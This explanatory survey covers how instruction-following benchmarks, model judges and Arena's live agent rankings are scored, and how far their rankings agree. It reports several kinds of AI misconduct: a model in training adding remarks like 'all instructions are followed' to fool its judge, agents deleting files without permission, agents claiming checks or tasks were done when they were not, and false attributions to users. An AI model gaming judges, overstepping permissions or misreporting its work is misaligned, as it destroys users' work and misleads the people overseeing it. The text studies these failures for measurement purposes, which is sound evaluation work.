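where $A$ is the share of secondary requirements met, and it passes if the score is above 0.8. In other words, it can miss some of the secondary requirements but must meet more than 60% of them. The threshold comes from feedback on how much users would tolerate. DeepSeek-V3 met 89.0% of all constraints, passed 74.0% of prompts by this rule, and fully complied with 64.8%.

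| Suite | Prompts | Who wrote the requirements | How requirements are related | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 500 | experts | independent | share of requirements met |
| FollowBench | 820 | language models and people | added one at a time | share met, share of answers that meet all, and levels passed in a row |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | human annotators | some depend on others | share met, after applying dependencies |
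| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | experts | independent | share of answers that meet all |

### Marking the dog answers

Suppose that one of Answer A's three care tips recommends grapes as a treat. Grapes can poison dogs, but the prompt never mentioned safety, so A still meets all four stated constraints. Answer B's four tips are all safe. Here is a rubric with safety added:

| Requirement | Answer A | Answer B |
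|---|---|---|
| Three paragraphs of description | yes | yes |
| Exactly five adjectives in each | yes | no |
| Bulleted list at the end | yes | yes |
| Three care tips | yes | no |
| Tips safe for the dog | no | yes |
| **Share of requirements met** | **4/5 = 0.8** | **3/5 = 0.6** |
| **All-or-nothing score** | **0** | **0** |

A still scores higher than B by share of requirements met, although A's advice could kill the dog. The all-or-nothing score fails both, so the grapes count the same as an extra adjective.

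If the rubric used CFBench's rule, with the safe tips and the three paragraphs as primary requirements, A would fail outright. B would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67 and also fail. Without its fourth tip, B would score 0.83 and pass, even with the wrong numbers of adjectives. Most users would probably agree with that result, but a teacher who needed the adjectives for a grammar exercise might not.

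A dependency rule would help here too, by making the safety question depend on whether the answer contains any tips. Without the rule, a judge might give the safety mark to an answer with no tips, because it contains no unsafe ones.

Suites differ in whether they include such needs. Qin and colleagues list truthfulness and harmlessness among the things InFoBench leaves out, and He and colleagues avoided prompts that also tested factual accuracy. But many of ComplexBench's questions concern helpfulness or factual accuracy, so its scores partly measure response quality.

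### Early checks on the markers

Comparisons of these suites' judges with people have given encouraging results. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4's marks matched the majority vote of three experts 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowdworkers. GPT-4 took an hour and cost about $19, while the experts took 24 hours and cost about $1,400.

In Jiang and colleagues' test of 100 answers, GPT-4 as judge agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than an expert, because a majority vote is more consistent than one person's marks and so easier to match, and the margin of error with 100 answers is about 6 points.

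AdvancedIF's judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, did less well, with an F1 score of 0.72 against human marks. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.52 before training on expert marks and 0.73 after. He and colleagues also found that a model in training began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which could fool a judge into giving it undeserved marks. They added a criterion that penalizes such remarks.

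LLMBar was an early attempt to test directly whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. It uses pairs in which the more attractive answer often breaks the instruction. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that even the best combinations of model and judge prompt had substantial room for improvement.

Newer judges do much better. *IF-RewardBench* tested 15 judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which are meant to mislead. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 88.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 88.1%. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.9% of the time, worse than guessing, so the attractive answers apparently did mislead it. LLMBar can still identify a weak judge but is no longer very informative about the strongest ones.

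### How well judges notice broken constraints

*IF-RewardBench*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is a harder test. It has 842 instructions with about five constraints each, and 6,011 answers from 16 models. The answers to each instruction all come from the same model, so they should be similar in style and writing quality and differ mainly in which constraints they meet.

Some constraints came with a program to check them. For the rest, two people marked each answer independently. A third person reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. The first two agreed on 92% of their marks, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa is lower because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

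$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators mark about 86% of constraints as satisfied, they will agree about 76% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of $(0.92-0.76)/(1-0.76) \approx 0.67$. In a later check, annotators agreed with the final marks 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

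The researchers then tested 22 judges and a separate group of people who had not produced the reference marks. The table shows some of the results when each marker had a list of the constraints.

| Marker | Satisfied constraints (F1) | Violated constraints (F1) | Ranking (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
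| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

A judge could score high on satisfied constraints without checking anything. The answers satisfy 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that said yes every time would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.85. It would score 0 on violated constraints. The scores for violated constraints are therefore a better test, and they also differ much more between judges.

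People also did much worse on violated constraints, with an F1 of 0.744. A marker would score about the same if it found 74% of the violations and 74% of the violations it reported were real. Checking compliance is evidently hard for both people and models, and Gemini 3 Pro's score was closer to people's than to DeepSeek-V3.2's. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the best model judges may now be even closer to people.

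For the ranking test, the researchers compared two answers only if one met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. A ranks above B on the four stated constraints, but neither ranks higher once the rubric includes safety, because each then meets a requirement that the other misses.

If ties are ignored, Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation of 0.609 means it put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 88% for people. Judges were less accurate at ranking answers from stronger models, probably because those answers contain fewer mistakes and differ less from one another. As the tested models improve, rubric scores may therefore become less accurate unless the judges improve too.

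### Marking with and without a checklist

The same study also had judges compare pairs of answers without a list of constraints, much as in MT-Bench, using a prompt that put instruction following first. Every general-purpose judge tested both with and without the list ranked the answers less accurately without it. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.395 to 0.288. All the reward models scored below 0.15. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2, had chosen correctly in 88.1% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so a judge that does well on those pairs may still miss finer distinctions.

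In some prompts, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, which contains the application developer's standing instructions. The system prompt should take priority, but without a checklist most judges preferred answers that followed the user. On the part of the test with many such conflicts, DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation was −0.474, so it tended to rank the answers in reverse order.

Earlier experiments also found that judges are poor at detecting compliance when asked about general quality. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 0 to 10 with a standard quality prompt and counted anything above 5 as compliant. Agreement with the experts fell from 88% to 67%. In a similar test by Wen and colleagues, agreement on individual questions was 75% with overall ratings and 86% when the judge answered each question separately. Pairwise win rates may therefore be weak evidence of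 compliance in large part because of what the judge is asked to do, which a rubric can correct without a better model.

A checklist has less advantage when the task is to pick one good answer. *IF-RewardBench* had judges choose the best of eight answers to each of 300 new prompts. GPT-5 mini's choices met 83.8% of the constraints when it used a checklist and 85.7% when it compared whole answers in pairs. Checklist scores often tie, and the paper averaged the results of tied answers. Comparing every pair gives the judge more chances to separate the answers.

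### Counting words and judging meaning

In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a single model judge with three human experts on 1,000 constraints. They also used programs to check the countable constraints.

| Type of constraint | Model judge and people (kappa) | Program and people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
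| Length | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Formatting | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Keywords | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Meaning | 0.74 | – |
| Logical rules | 0.68 | – |

The judge's marks for length were right 71% of the time. The programs' marks matched people's perfectly, which is possible only if both define a word the same way.

Wen and colleagues found a similar difference in 2024. On questions that a program could check, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 82% of the time. When GPT-4 first picked out the relevant part of the answer and a program then checked it, agreement rose to 95%. Only 17% of the questions were of this kind, so overall agreement rose by 2 points.

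*IF-RewardBench* seems to contradict this. Its judges did relatively well on numerical and formatting constraints, and worst on style and on adapting to a situation. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while many of the newer judges reason before they answer and can count as they go. Turning off reasoning in one of them, GLM-4.6, lowered its rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.284. Some numerical constraints are also easy to check, since counting three bullet points takes much less care than counting 300 words.

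A program can rarely check constraints on meaning. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, studied requirements such as giving evidence for every claim and avoiding words like "best" without a source. They had GPT-4o mini and two experts mark 250 answers to marketing and business prompts. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94.

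Purpura and colleagues call this a high degree of reliability. But if the figures are shares of marks, the judge disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other. The judge may also have been lenient. It found no contradictions in any answers from five of the seven models tested, three of which had only 8 billion parameters. Short marketing texts may contain few contradictions, but perfect scores from a small judge are worth spot-checking.

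### Choosing a marker for each constraint

A program should check any instruction that can be verified by counting or matching text, such as word limits, required keywords and valid JSON. Newer judge models may count well enough, but a program is cheaper to run and gives the same result every time.

Many constraints need both a judge and a program. *IF-RewardBench* gives the example of a prompt for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can count the words but may not detect where each title begins, so a judge should find the titles first. In the dog prompt, a judge could separate the description from the care tips. The program would then count three paragraphs, without counting the list as a fourth.

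A model judge is the practical choice for checking meaning, logic and unstated needs such as safe advice. It should mark one requirement at a time, with reasoning turned on. Repeating the marking also helps. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's rank correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, though further repeats added nothing. People should check a sample of the marks, particularly the passes, because judges are weakest at noticing violations.

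Style is harder to judge. One FollowBench prompt asks for an answer in the manner of Shakespeare with a touch of humor, and readers may disagree about whether an answer is funny. But people matched the reference marks much better than the judges did, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain the judges' low scores on style. *IF-RewardBench* suggests that a plain yes or no may be too crude for such constraints. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), another test of judges, adds a "partial" mark for requirements that an answer only partly meets.

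People disagree most obviously when a requirement has no clear threshold, as with "helpful", or when two answers break the same constraint to different degrees. Test designers often remove such cases. *IF-RewardBench* kept a pair of answers only if two reviewers both found the ranking correct and unambiguous, which removed 28.8% of the pairs. Judges and people would probably both have scored lower if the contested pairs had stayed in.

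## Long conversations and agent sessions

IFEval, InFoBench and most other fixed suites score one answer to one prompt. Real conversations are longer, and the next answer may have to follow instructions from several earlier messages or from someone other than the user.

### What a single prompt leaves out

Suppose a school's website has a writing assistant whose system prompt tells the model to write for ten-year-olds and never to recommend products. A teacher enters the dog prompt and adds that every paragraph in the conversation should have exactly five adjectives. Three messages later, the teacher asks for a paragraph about cats.

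That last message contains no constraint, but the paragraph must still have exactly five adjectives and use language that suits a ten-year-old. If the teacher then asks for the best brand of cat food, the model should decline to name one, because the system prompt takes priority over the user's request. A judge who saw only the teacher's question would probably give this answer a lower score for being unhelpful.

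Corrections add another difficulty. When the teacher writes "three tips, not four", the model has to remove one tip without changing the others. If it goes back to four tips two messages later, that is a new failure.

An agent, a model that uses tools such as a file editor to carry out a task, can break instructions through its actions as well as its words. The teacher might let the agent edit one worksheet and tell it to leave the other files alone. If the agent deletes an old worksheet to tidy up, it has broken that instruction and lost the file, even if its description of dogs is perfect.

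### Fixed suites for conversations and agents

For *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI assembled 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Every model receives the same history, including the assistant's earlier replies, and answers only the last message. The conversations test whether a model can:

- keep to an instruction from the start of the conversation
- use details the user mentioned earlier, such as a dog's allergy when the user later asks for treats
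- edit a text through several versions without mixing them up
- stay consistent with its earlier answers, even when the user pushes back

A model judge then answers a yes-or-no question written for that conversation, such as whether the treats leave out the ingredient. Only the test of earlier instructions measures compliance alone, so the overall score also reflects memory and consistency.

At first the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 69.6% for GPT-5. OpenAI had replaced the suite's GPT-4o judge with o3-mini because GPT-4o often marked answers wrongly, so some of the increase may come from the change of judge. Models released since then presumably score higher.

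*AgentIF*, by Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), tests the long instructions that developers write for agents. Its 707 instructions come from 50 applications and average 1,723 words, with about 12 constraints each. Some constraints govern which tools the model may call and how. Others apply only under certain conditions, which the model has to recognize. A program, a model judge or both check the response against each constraint.

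In the first results, the best model met about 60% of the constraints and fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions. If its failures had been spread evenly, it would have fully complied with almost no instructions that had 12 constraints each ($0.6^{12} \approx 0.2\%$). The failures must therefore have clustered in certain instructions, much as GPT-5's did on IFEval++.

Fixed suites with several turns continue to appear. Meta's AdvancedIF includes system prompts and earlier turns among its prompts. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests models in multi-turn scenarios designed to push them into bad behavior, and grades 37 kinds of behavior by degree rather than as right or wrong. It covers alignment in general, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored an instruction.

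Because these suites use a fixed conversation history, they only partly test how a model handles corrections. The history can include a user's complaint, but the model being tested did not write the reply that caused it. If the model's revision is also wrong, there is no user to point that out.

### Agent Arena

Arena has been adding measures other than votes. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, and AutoEval, which estimates a model's rating while votes are still coming in. In Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June, a user works with one agent, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and Arena scores what happens during the session instead of comparing two answers.

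Arena (2026) calls each behavior it measures a signal, and started with five. By November it had dropped one and redefined two.

| Signal in June | What raised a model's score in June | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | the user's final click on a task is "approve" | now called Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | the user's praise outnumbers complaints | none |
| Steerability | the user accepts the fix after a correction | now covers every turn that Arena can judge |
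| Bash recovery | the agent needs few attempts to get past its own command-line error | now called Bash Reliability, and counts failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | the agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | no longer in the index |

Of these signals, steerability comes closest to measuring instruction following, because a correction is an instruction that the next reply either carries out or doesn't. Confirmed success and praise record whether the user was satisfied, as a vote does, and the two technical signals measure competence with tools. None of the signals involves checking an answer against a list of stated constraints.

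Arena's sessions are closer to real work than most test prompts. In one week Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research (10.8%) and planning or brainstorming (10.6%). About three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool, and the average was roughly 16.5 tool calls. In about a third of recent sessions, the model had at least 128,000 tokens of text, as long as many novels, to take into account by the final turn.

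Arena also noticed that most people begin by delegating a whole task, then take back control once they have seen the first response. Many instructions therefore come after the work has started, and a test that puts every instruction in the first prompt cannot include them. When the first message asks for several things, agents usually attempt them all, and when they fail, they typically leave one unfinished.

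### From events to a ranking

Arena assigns each session to a model at random and does not reveal which one. The model acts as the orchestrator, which decides what tools to call. Arena then estimates how much better or worse sessions go with that model than with an average one. In simplified form, for $M$ models and one signal,

$$\text{effect of model } m = \bar y_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bar y_j \qquad\qquad \bar y_m = \frac{\sum_{i \in m} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i \in m} w_i}$$

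Here $y_i$ is the result of session $i$, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\bar y_m$ is the weighted average over the sessions that model $m$ handled. The weight $w_i$ is larger for recent sessions. Arena calculates a 95% margin of error for every effect and averages the signals equally into one index.

A model's effect, like an arena rating, depends on which other models are included. Suppose three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of their sessions. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model joins and succeeds in 80%, the average rises to 65% and the first model's effect falls to +5, although its success rate is still 70%.

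On 13 August, Arena (2026) published these effects as percentages, with Claude Opus 5 (High) at +12.19%, but by 22 November it had switched to four-digit scores. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks 69 models on about 1.06 million sessions.

| Model (highest setting) | Index | Task Completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
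| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

These scores look like the ratings on Arena's text leaderboard, but they don't come from a Bradley-Terry model, so the formula that turns a 107-point gap into an expected share of votes doesn't apply.

Fable 5.2 leads the index by a wide margin, but Sonnet 5.5 scores slightly higher on whether users confirm that the task is done, and it costs about a quarter as much. If the index is a plain average of the four signals, Fable 5.2 averages about 1,537 on the other three. For someone choosing a model to follow instructions, the steerability ranking, which Arena publishes separately, is therefore a better place to start than the overall index.

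### Two versions of steerability

In June, Arena defined steerability as the share of corrections that led to a fix the user accepted. Arena replaced this definition on 30 September because the old definition gave a model no credit for being right the first time. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The new version scores every turn that Arena can judge and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single correction the model resolves immediately.

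The two versions can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose models T and U each make 100 first attempts. The user corrects every mistake once and gives up if the second attempt also fails. The table simplifies the new version's score to the share of all turns that the user accepts.

| | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts accepted | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fixes accepted | 6 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
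| **First version** (fixes only) | 6/10 = **60%** | 32/40 = **80%** |
| **New version** (every turn) | 96/110 = **87%** | 92/140 = **66%** |

U wins under the first version and T under the new one. If each failed fix counted twice, to roughly approximate Arena's heavier penalty, both scores would fall, but T would still lead 84% to 60%.

Most users would prefer T because it interrupts them for a correction 10 times instead of 40 and leaves four tasks unfinished instead of eight. But T is worse at taking corrections, and the new score doesn't show this. A developer whose users constantly change their instructions might want to know that, so it would still be useful to report the old ratio, under a different name, next to the new score.

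Arena found a similar flaw in its command-line signal and revised the signal on 12 October. The old score included only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that never made an error got no credit. Simple rules had also misclassified some correct tests and empty searches as failures. A model judge now assesses the purpose and outcome of each command.

Arena has not updated all of its documentation to match the new definitions. Its help page on Agent Mode (Arena, 2026), last updated on 18 November, still describes steerability as what happens after a user pushes back, and it gives both the old and the new account of the command-line signal. The changelog explains why the definitions changed, so the help page is probably out of date.

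Even the new steerability score doesn't measure compliance if it relies on users' reactions, as the original did. A user who likes Answer B and doesn't count its adjectives won't correct it. If a prompt leaves something out, a user can also correct an answer that did exactly what the prompt asked. According to its help page, Arena handles one version of this problem by counting a reply as successful if the user moves on in a new direction.

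### The Alignment Index

On 8 October, Arena introduced a separate index of three failures in agent sessions. An unauthorized action goes beyond the user's request or permissions. In a false attribution, the agent credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts. In a deceptive completion, the agent claims to have finished a task when it hasn't.

Here is how each might occur in the teacher's session, and whether it breaks an instruction.

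| Failure | Invented example | Failure to follow instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | The agent deletes an old worksheet after the teacher told it to leave the other files alone. | Yes |
| False attribution | The agent says the teacher asked for the deletion. | Not in itself, because it is a false statement about the instructions |
| Deceptive completion | The agent says the worksheet is finished, but one paragraph is missing. | The missing paragraph is, but the claim is a failure of honesty |

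Unauthorized actions don't always break a stated constraint. If the teacher had never mentioned the other files, deleting one would still be wrong, but the agent would have violated an obvious expectation instead of an explicit limit.

An agent that failed every task and admitted it each time would have a perfect record on deceptive completion, better than that of an agent that finished 95% of its tasks and lied about the rest. The index is useful because it detects lies that a user may not discover until much later, but it can't replace a measure of how often the agent does what the user asked.

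The first results covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports improvement from one generation of models to the next. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

Such failures are probably rare, which makes small differences between models hard to measure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions drawn from a public dataset. Arena averages about 3,300 sessions per model, so a 1.8% rate would mean about 60 failures per model. The margin of error on that rate would be nearly half a percentage point, so a model at 1.8% would be indistinguishable from one at 2.1%.

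### Random assignment and its limits

If people chose their own models, programmers might prefer one and students another, and the scores would partly reflect their different tasks. Arena protects against this mainly by assigning models at random. With enough sessions, each model should get a similar mix of easy and hard tasks and of patient and demanding users.

But that balance holds only for the sessions as a whole. Suppose models V and W each fix 90% of their mistakes on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones. V makes mistakes only on hard tasks, so its score under the first version of steerability is 50%. W makes as many mistakes on easy tasks as on hard ones, so it scores 70%. Random assignment gave both models the same tasks, but which tasks needed corrections depended on the models' own behavior. Scoring every turn removes much of this problem, which is a stronger reason for the September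 change than the one Arena gave.

The other signals still have some of this problem. Task Completion depends on users clicking a button, and a model that irritates people may affect which users click.

Models also join the site at different times, so a model added in November has no sessions with September's users. Arena gives recent sessions more weight to reduce the effect of such changes, but this can't make the two groups of users identical. Arena's system may also switch models in the middle of a session if a response is likely to fail. Crediting the whole session to the first model could raise its score for work the second model did, so Arena needs to exclude or split these sessions.

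Arena also produced the results with its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In September, Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. A company that uses a different harness should therefore be especially cautious about Arena's cost figures.

### Who labels the events

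A click on "approve" needs no interpretation, but deciding whether a message is a correction or whether an agent exceeded its permissions takes judgment. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, only a model can make most of these judgments.

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge produces many false alarms. Suppose 1.8% of sessions contain a deceptive completion, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would flag 162 deceptive ones and 98 honest ones, so nearly 38% of the flagged sessions would be honest. If it also misread one company's style more often than another's, the ranking could change.

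In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers refined the judge's rubric mainly to avoid false positives among severe cases, and had the judge mark separately whether a decision was a "tough call". A case was severe only if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as destructive changes that are hard to undo.

Arena itself reported in September that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. That experiment measured preferences, and deciding whether an agent deleted a file depends less on taste. Still, when a judge labels the work of its own model family, its labels should be checked against human labels.

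### Sessions that outsiders can't repeat

Anyone can run IFEval's prompts on a new model and check the result, but a live agent session can't be reused this way, even with a complete transcript, because the user's later messages respond to what the original model did. For example, the user's third message might correct a mistake that a different model would not have made.

Outsiders would need the transcripts to check the labels, but real sessions may contain private files and unpublished work. For its vote-based rankings, Arena publishes the ranking code and a fraction of the data. After both changes to the agent signals, it promised to add recalculated scores to its public datasets. Readers can use those scores to see how a new definition changes the models' results, but not to check whether the judge was right about a particular session. The misalignment study's labels are easier to check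 because some of its sessions come from a public dataset that another team could label again.

Arena's newest leaderboard, published on 3 December, uses a fixed suite instead of live users so that every model faces the same requests. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times per model in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other models judged whether the agent had helped, and a model does well by refusing what the user wants.

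The same design could test ordinary instruction following. Researchers could take real sessions where the user set a clear limit, copy the files and messages up to that point, and have each model continue from there. Programs could then check which files each agent had changed. The test would leave out the user's later corrections, but it would directly measure whether an agent stays within the limit.

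## How far the rankings agree

In 2024, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto ranked models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters. In 2026, several leading models ranked in almost the opposite order on IFBench and Arena. Both results depend heavily on which models are compared. A more basic reason for the difference is that researchers designed the first two tests to predict votes and IFBench to check whether responses meet constraints.

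### The published correlations

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Arena in early 2024 on the 38 models both had ranked. Correcting AlpacaEval for response length raised its Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is not quite certain, because its p-value in a resampling test was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Li and colleagues used 20 models from Arena's ranking of 13 April 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the best at the time, down to Vicuna 33B and Llama 2 70B. They first compared each test with Arena's ranking from all English votes, then with a style-corrected ranking based only on hard English prompts.

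| Test | 38 shared models (34 for MT-Bench), early 2024 | 20 models, all English votes | Hard English prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.94 | – | – |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench | lower than 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | – | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto with style control | – | – | 0.99 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval has three different correlations with Arena in this table, although its scoring method never changed. Its correlation with the last reference ranking is lower than MT-Bench's.

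Arena-Hard-Auto's best-known statistic, a "98.6% correlation" with human preference, comes from the 0.99 in the bottom row. That figure applies only when both rankings correct for style and the votes come from hard prompts. LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* page repeats it without stating those conditions. The page also describes two newer judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but neither produced the figure.

Spearman's coefficient also makes the agreement look closer than Kendall's does. For the 20 models and all English votes, Arena-Hard-Auto's Kendall correlation was 0.80. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the test and the votes ranked roughly 19 of them in opposite orders. MT-Bench's correlation was 0.64, which corresponds to about 34 pairs in opposite orders.

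### Agreement by design

Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" that they want to approximate cheaply. They compared four ways of calculating AlpacaEval's score, including the raw win rate, on three measures, one of which was correlation with Arena. Li and colleagues made agreement with human preference one of their two requirements for a good test. They took their prompts from Arena, fitted the same kind of rating model as Arena and corrected for the same features of style.

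Agreement with Arena also depends on which model acts as judge. When Li and colleagues had different models judge Arena-Hard-Auto, the correlation with Arena was 0.71 for Llama 3 70B, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Combining the last two gave 0.97, making that pair the best of these options for predicting votes. Claude 3 Opus's preferences were further from the voters' than those of GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these figures don't show that it was worse at noticing broken constraints.

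A high correlation therefore means that a test's results closely match the votes, including any mistakes the voters make. If no voter counts the adjectives in the dog answers, a judge that doesn't count them either could match the votes perfectly, while a judge that counts correctly would match them less well. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features and miss qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Compliance with a word count is also harder to check, and none of these correlations measures it.

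A test that imitates votes is still useful, because a developer who wants to know which of two versions people will prefer can get an answer for about $20 instead of waiting for thousands of votes. But the test's correlation with those votes is not evidence that it measures instruction following.

### How the choice of models changes the result

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined results up to January 2024 from more than 40 tests to find out how much such correlations depend on the researchers' choices. The table gives some of their Kendall correlations, each based on 20 randomly chosen models.

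| Test | With Arena | With MT-Bench | With MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.87 | – | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | 0.76 | 0.75 | – |
| Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

AlpacaEval's rankings agree well with Arena's but only moderately with MT-Bench's, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities.

MMLU correlates with Arena almost as strongly as AlpacaEval does, even though its knowledge questions measure neither preference nor compliance with a constraint such as a word limit. This is probably because strong models tend to be strong at most things. Perlitz and colleagues warn against mistaking this general strength for evidence that two tests measure the same quality. A correlation of 0.76 with Arena would therefore not be enough to show that a new test measures instruction following.

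The correlation between Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models the researchers included. When they repeatedly drew a handful of models at random, the correlations had a standard deviation of almost 0.25. Correlations were also lower among models with neighboring ranks than among models drawn from the whole range. Perlitz and colleagues observe that tests almost never agree on the top three.

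Some researchers call agreement between two tests high when the coefficient is above 0.7 or 0.8, whichever coefficient they use. But Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, is typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's for the same pair of tests. A pair could therefore pass the threshold with Pearson's and fail it with Kendall's.

They recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, combining several tests into one reference, and comparing each correlation with those that other tests achieve. These steps cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for small groups of closely ranked models, which is the most useful advice for anyone choosing between the top models.

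### A correlation that vanishes at the top

An invented example shows why. Suppose two tests each rank the same 30 models. They put the models from 11th to 30th place in exactly the same order, but they disagree about the first ten:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the first test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank on the second test | 5 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

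The squared differences in rank add up to 164, and the last 20 models add nothing. Spearman's coefficient for all 30 models and for the top ten is therefore

$$\rho_{30} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 164}{30 \times 899} \approx 0.96 \qquad\qquad \rho_{10} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 164}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.01$$

Kendall's coefficient also falls, from 0.90 for all 30 models to 0.02 for the top ten. The two tests rank 22 pairs of models in opposite order, all of them within the top ten. Those 22 are a small share of the 435 pairs in the whole list but almost half of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

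A correlation of 0.96 between two tests would be in line with the published figures for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. With a correlation that high, either test's ranking would help someone avoid a bad model, but it might not show how the other test ranks the best ten.

### IFBench against the votes

IFBench is a better comparison with Arena than AlpacaEval is, because it wasn't designed to predict votes. In May 2026, Ai2 published IFBench scores for several leading models, measured by Artificial Analysis. Four of them appear in Arena's top ten from a month earlier, which the Japanese bank MUFG reproduced in *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026). A fifth, Claude Opus 4.7, was not in that top ten, so its position comes from Arena's ranking of 22 November. None of the other four was in the top 15 of that ranking, so Claude Opus 4.7 must rank above them all.

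| Model | IFBench, May 2026 | Arena position | IFBench order | Arena order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9% | 7th in April | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0% | 10th in April, 50th in November | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 3rd in April | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 6th in April | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | between 54.3% and 58.6% | 10th in November | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences between the last two columns add up to 36, so

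$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 36}{5 \times 24} = -0.8$$

The two rankings order eight of the ten pairs of models differently, which gives a Kendall's coefficient of −0.6. Taken at face value, this means that models with higher IFBench scores tend to be less popular.

Five models are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. The result also changes with small, defensible choices. MUFG lists another version of Grok 4.20 in fourth place, and using that version gives −0.5. Swapping the two Gemini models on IFBench, where less than one percentage point separates them, also gives −0.5. Making both changes gives −0.2.

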